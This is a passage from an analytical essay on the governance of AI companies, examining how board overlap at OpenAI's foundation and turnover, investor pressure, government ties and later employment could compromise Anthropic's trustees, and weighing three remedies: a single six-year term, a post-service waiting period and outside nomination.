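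In November 2025, Lars Rebien Sørensen, chair of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, also became chair of the Danish drug company it controls. Critics also cite that foundation as having a fully independent board, but his appointment weakens the comparison. When a foundation controls a company, some overlap between their boards may be expected, but at OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

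Turnover has done little to separate the two boards. The Foundation put David Vélez and Robin Vince on both when they joined, so neither first oversaw the company solely as a Foundation director. Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board alone is the best evidence against capture. Jesse Fried does not expect the current board to remain friendly forever. He said in Fortune (2026) that the directors are no more constrained than those of 2023 were, and that a structure has to work with successors who are "not as congenial."

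### Investors

Investors have fewer ways to use turnover. They do not choose Anthropic's trustees or vote on their renewal, and since the listing they cannot fill a board seat without the founders. Anthropic says that trustees are independent of investors as well as management. But the ban on equity covers trustees and not directors, whom companies commonly pay in stock. The four directors the Trust elects could therefore have a financial reason to side with shareholders, and the trustees would have to notice if they did and replace them.

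Even so, trustees may give in to investors because the company needs money, which is part of the usual fear Fried and Reiter describe. That need does not depend on how long a trustee serves. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It has to get the rest from customers, lenders or shareholders. Trustees in any term would hear that a delayed model puts those payments at risk.

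Short service could make that argument harder to resist, since a new trustee has not seen whether earlier warnings came true. Competition adds to the pressure. Fried and Reiter point out that companies without such overseers will rush to take any profitable opportunity a more cautious company gives up, so even a trustee who cares only about humanity may doubt that holding back would achieve anything.

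Later employment is open to investors too. Anthropic's published rule would not stop a trustee from leaving for Amazon or Google.

### Governments

No government can appoint or dismiss a trustee, but many people who qualify have worked in government and may want to again. Christiano left the Trust for a government post. Anthropic says Richard Fontaine's government career included four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Liddell was an official in Trump's White House.

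Such people may be better than most at resisting improper demands, because they know what officials can lawfully require. But they may also be reluctant to offend an administration that could offer them their next post. Bernanke, who is in his seventies and has already run the Federal Reserve, has less to gain from officials than a mid-career policy expert.

Turnover matters more when a government has leverage over the company. The blacklisting and the sales ban of 2026 gave Anthropic a commercial reason to want trustees and directors who were on good terms with the administration, and each vacancy was a chance to suggest one. There is no evidence that this influenced any appointment, and Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision in court. But if an official pressed for a trustee's departure, a one-year term would make it easy to comply, because the other trustees could let the term run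 out without giving a reason.

### Three possible remedies

One remedy is a longer term, say six years, with no renewal. Another is a waiting period before a trustee or foundation director can work for the company. A third is to have an outside body nominate members. The table shows how each would apply to the cases above.

| Remedy | Cuéllar's move | A trustee who needs colleagues' votes to stay | OpenAI's shared directors |
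|---|---|---|---|
| Single six-year term | Would not have prevented it | Would no longer need them | Would leave over time, but the same board would choose their successors |
| Two-year waiting period | Would have delayed it to August 2028 | No effect | No effect |
| Outside nomination | Probably would not have prevented it | No effect, unless the outside body also decided renewals | Could give way to directors with no seat at the company |

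A single six-year term would free trustees to offend one another as well as managers. If everyone served in full, the Trust would also have a vacancy only every fourteen months or so, instead of every eight months as it has so far, and managers would have fewer appointments to comment on. But an idle or unsuitable trustee could stay for six years unless the Trust found grounds for removal, and an excellent one would have to leave just as their experience was becoming useful. A long term also doesn't guarantee that people will stay. Federal Reserve governors have fourteen-year terms and cannot be reappointed after serving a full one, but most leave years early. A trustee in the sixth year would also be looking for other work, which would make the company's job offers more tempting.

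The waiting period deals with that temptation directly, and it is the only one of the three that would have changed what happened in August 2026. American law already has a similar waiting period for auditors. An accounting firm generally cannot audit a company whose finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. For trustees, the rule would have to cover consulting work and stock as well as jobs, and managers could not be allowed to waive it. It would work better if trustees also had to disclose job talks, and withdraw from related decisions, as soon as the talks begin.

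Making former trustees wait before they can work for the company would make trustees harder to recruit. Few people understand both AI and public institutions, and some would decline a part-time post that barred them from one of the field's main employers for years. Anthropic would also have had to find someone else to deal with Washington at a difficult time. Paying former trustees while they wait would reduce the recruitment problem but leave them dependent on the company's money. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar people from taking a job, so a trustee's promise to wait might not hold up in court.

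Outside nomination is the most far-reaching of these remedies because only it would stop a captured body from choosing more people like itself. At OpenAI, an outside panel could nominate a majority of the Foundation's directors from people with no seat on the company's board. Such a panel would not have prevented Cuéllar's move, since a former state supreme court justice who ran a major research institute is the sort of candidate it would pick.

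The panel could itself be captured. Universities take research money from AI companies, and a government panel would give officials a say in appointments, which they now lack. In a year when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, that could have been worse than letting the trustees choose. An extra stage would also slow each search, and the Trust's seats have already been empty 30% of the time.
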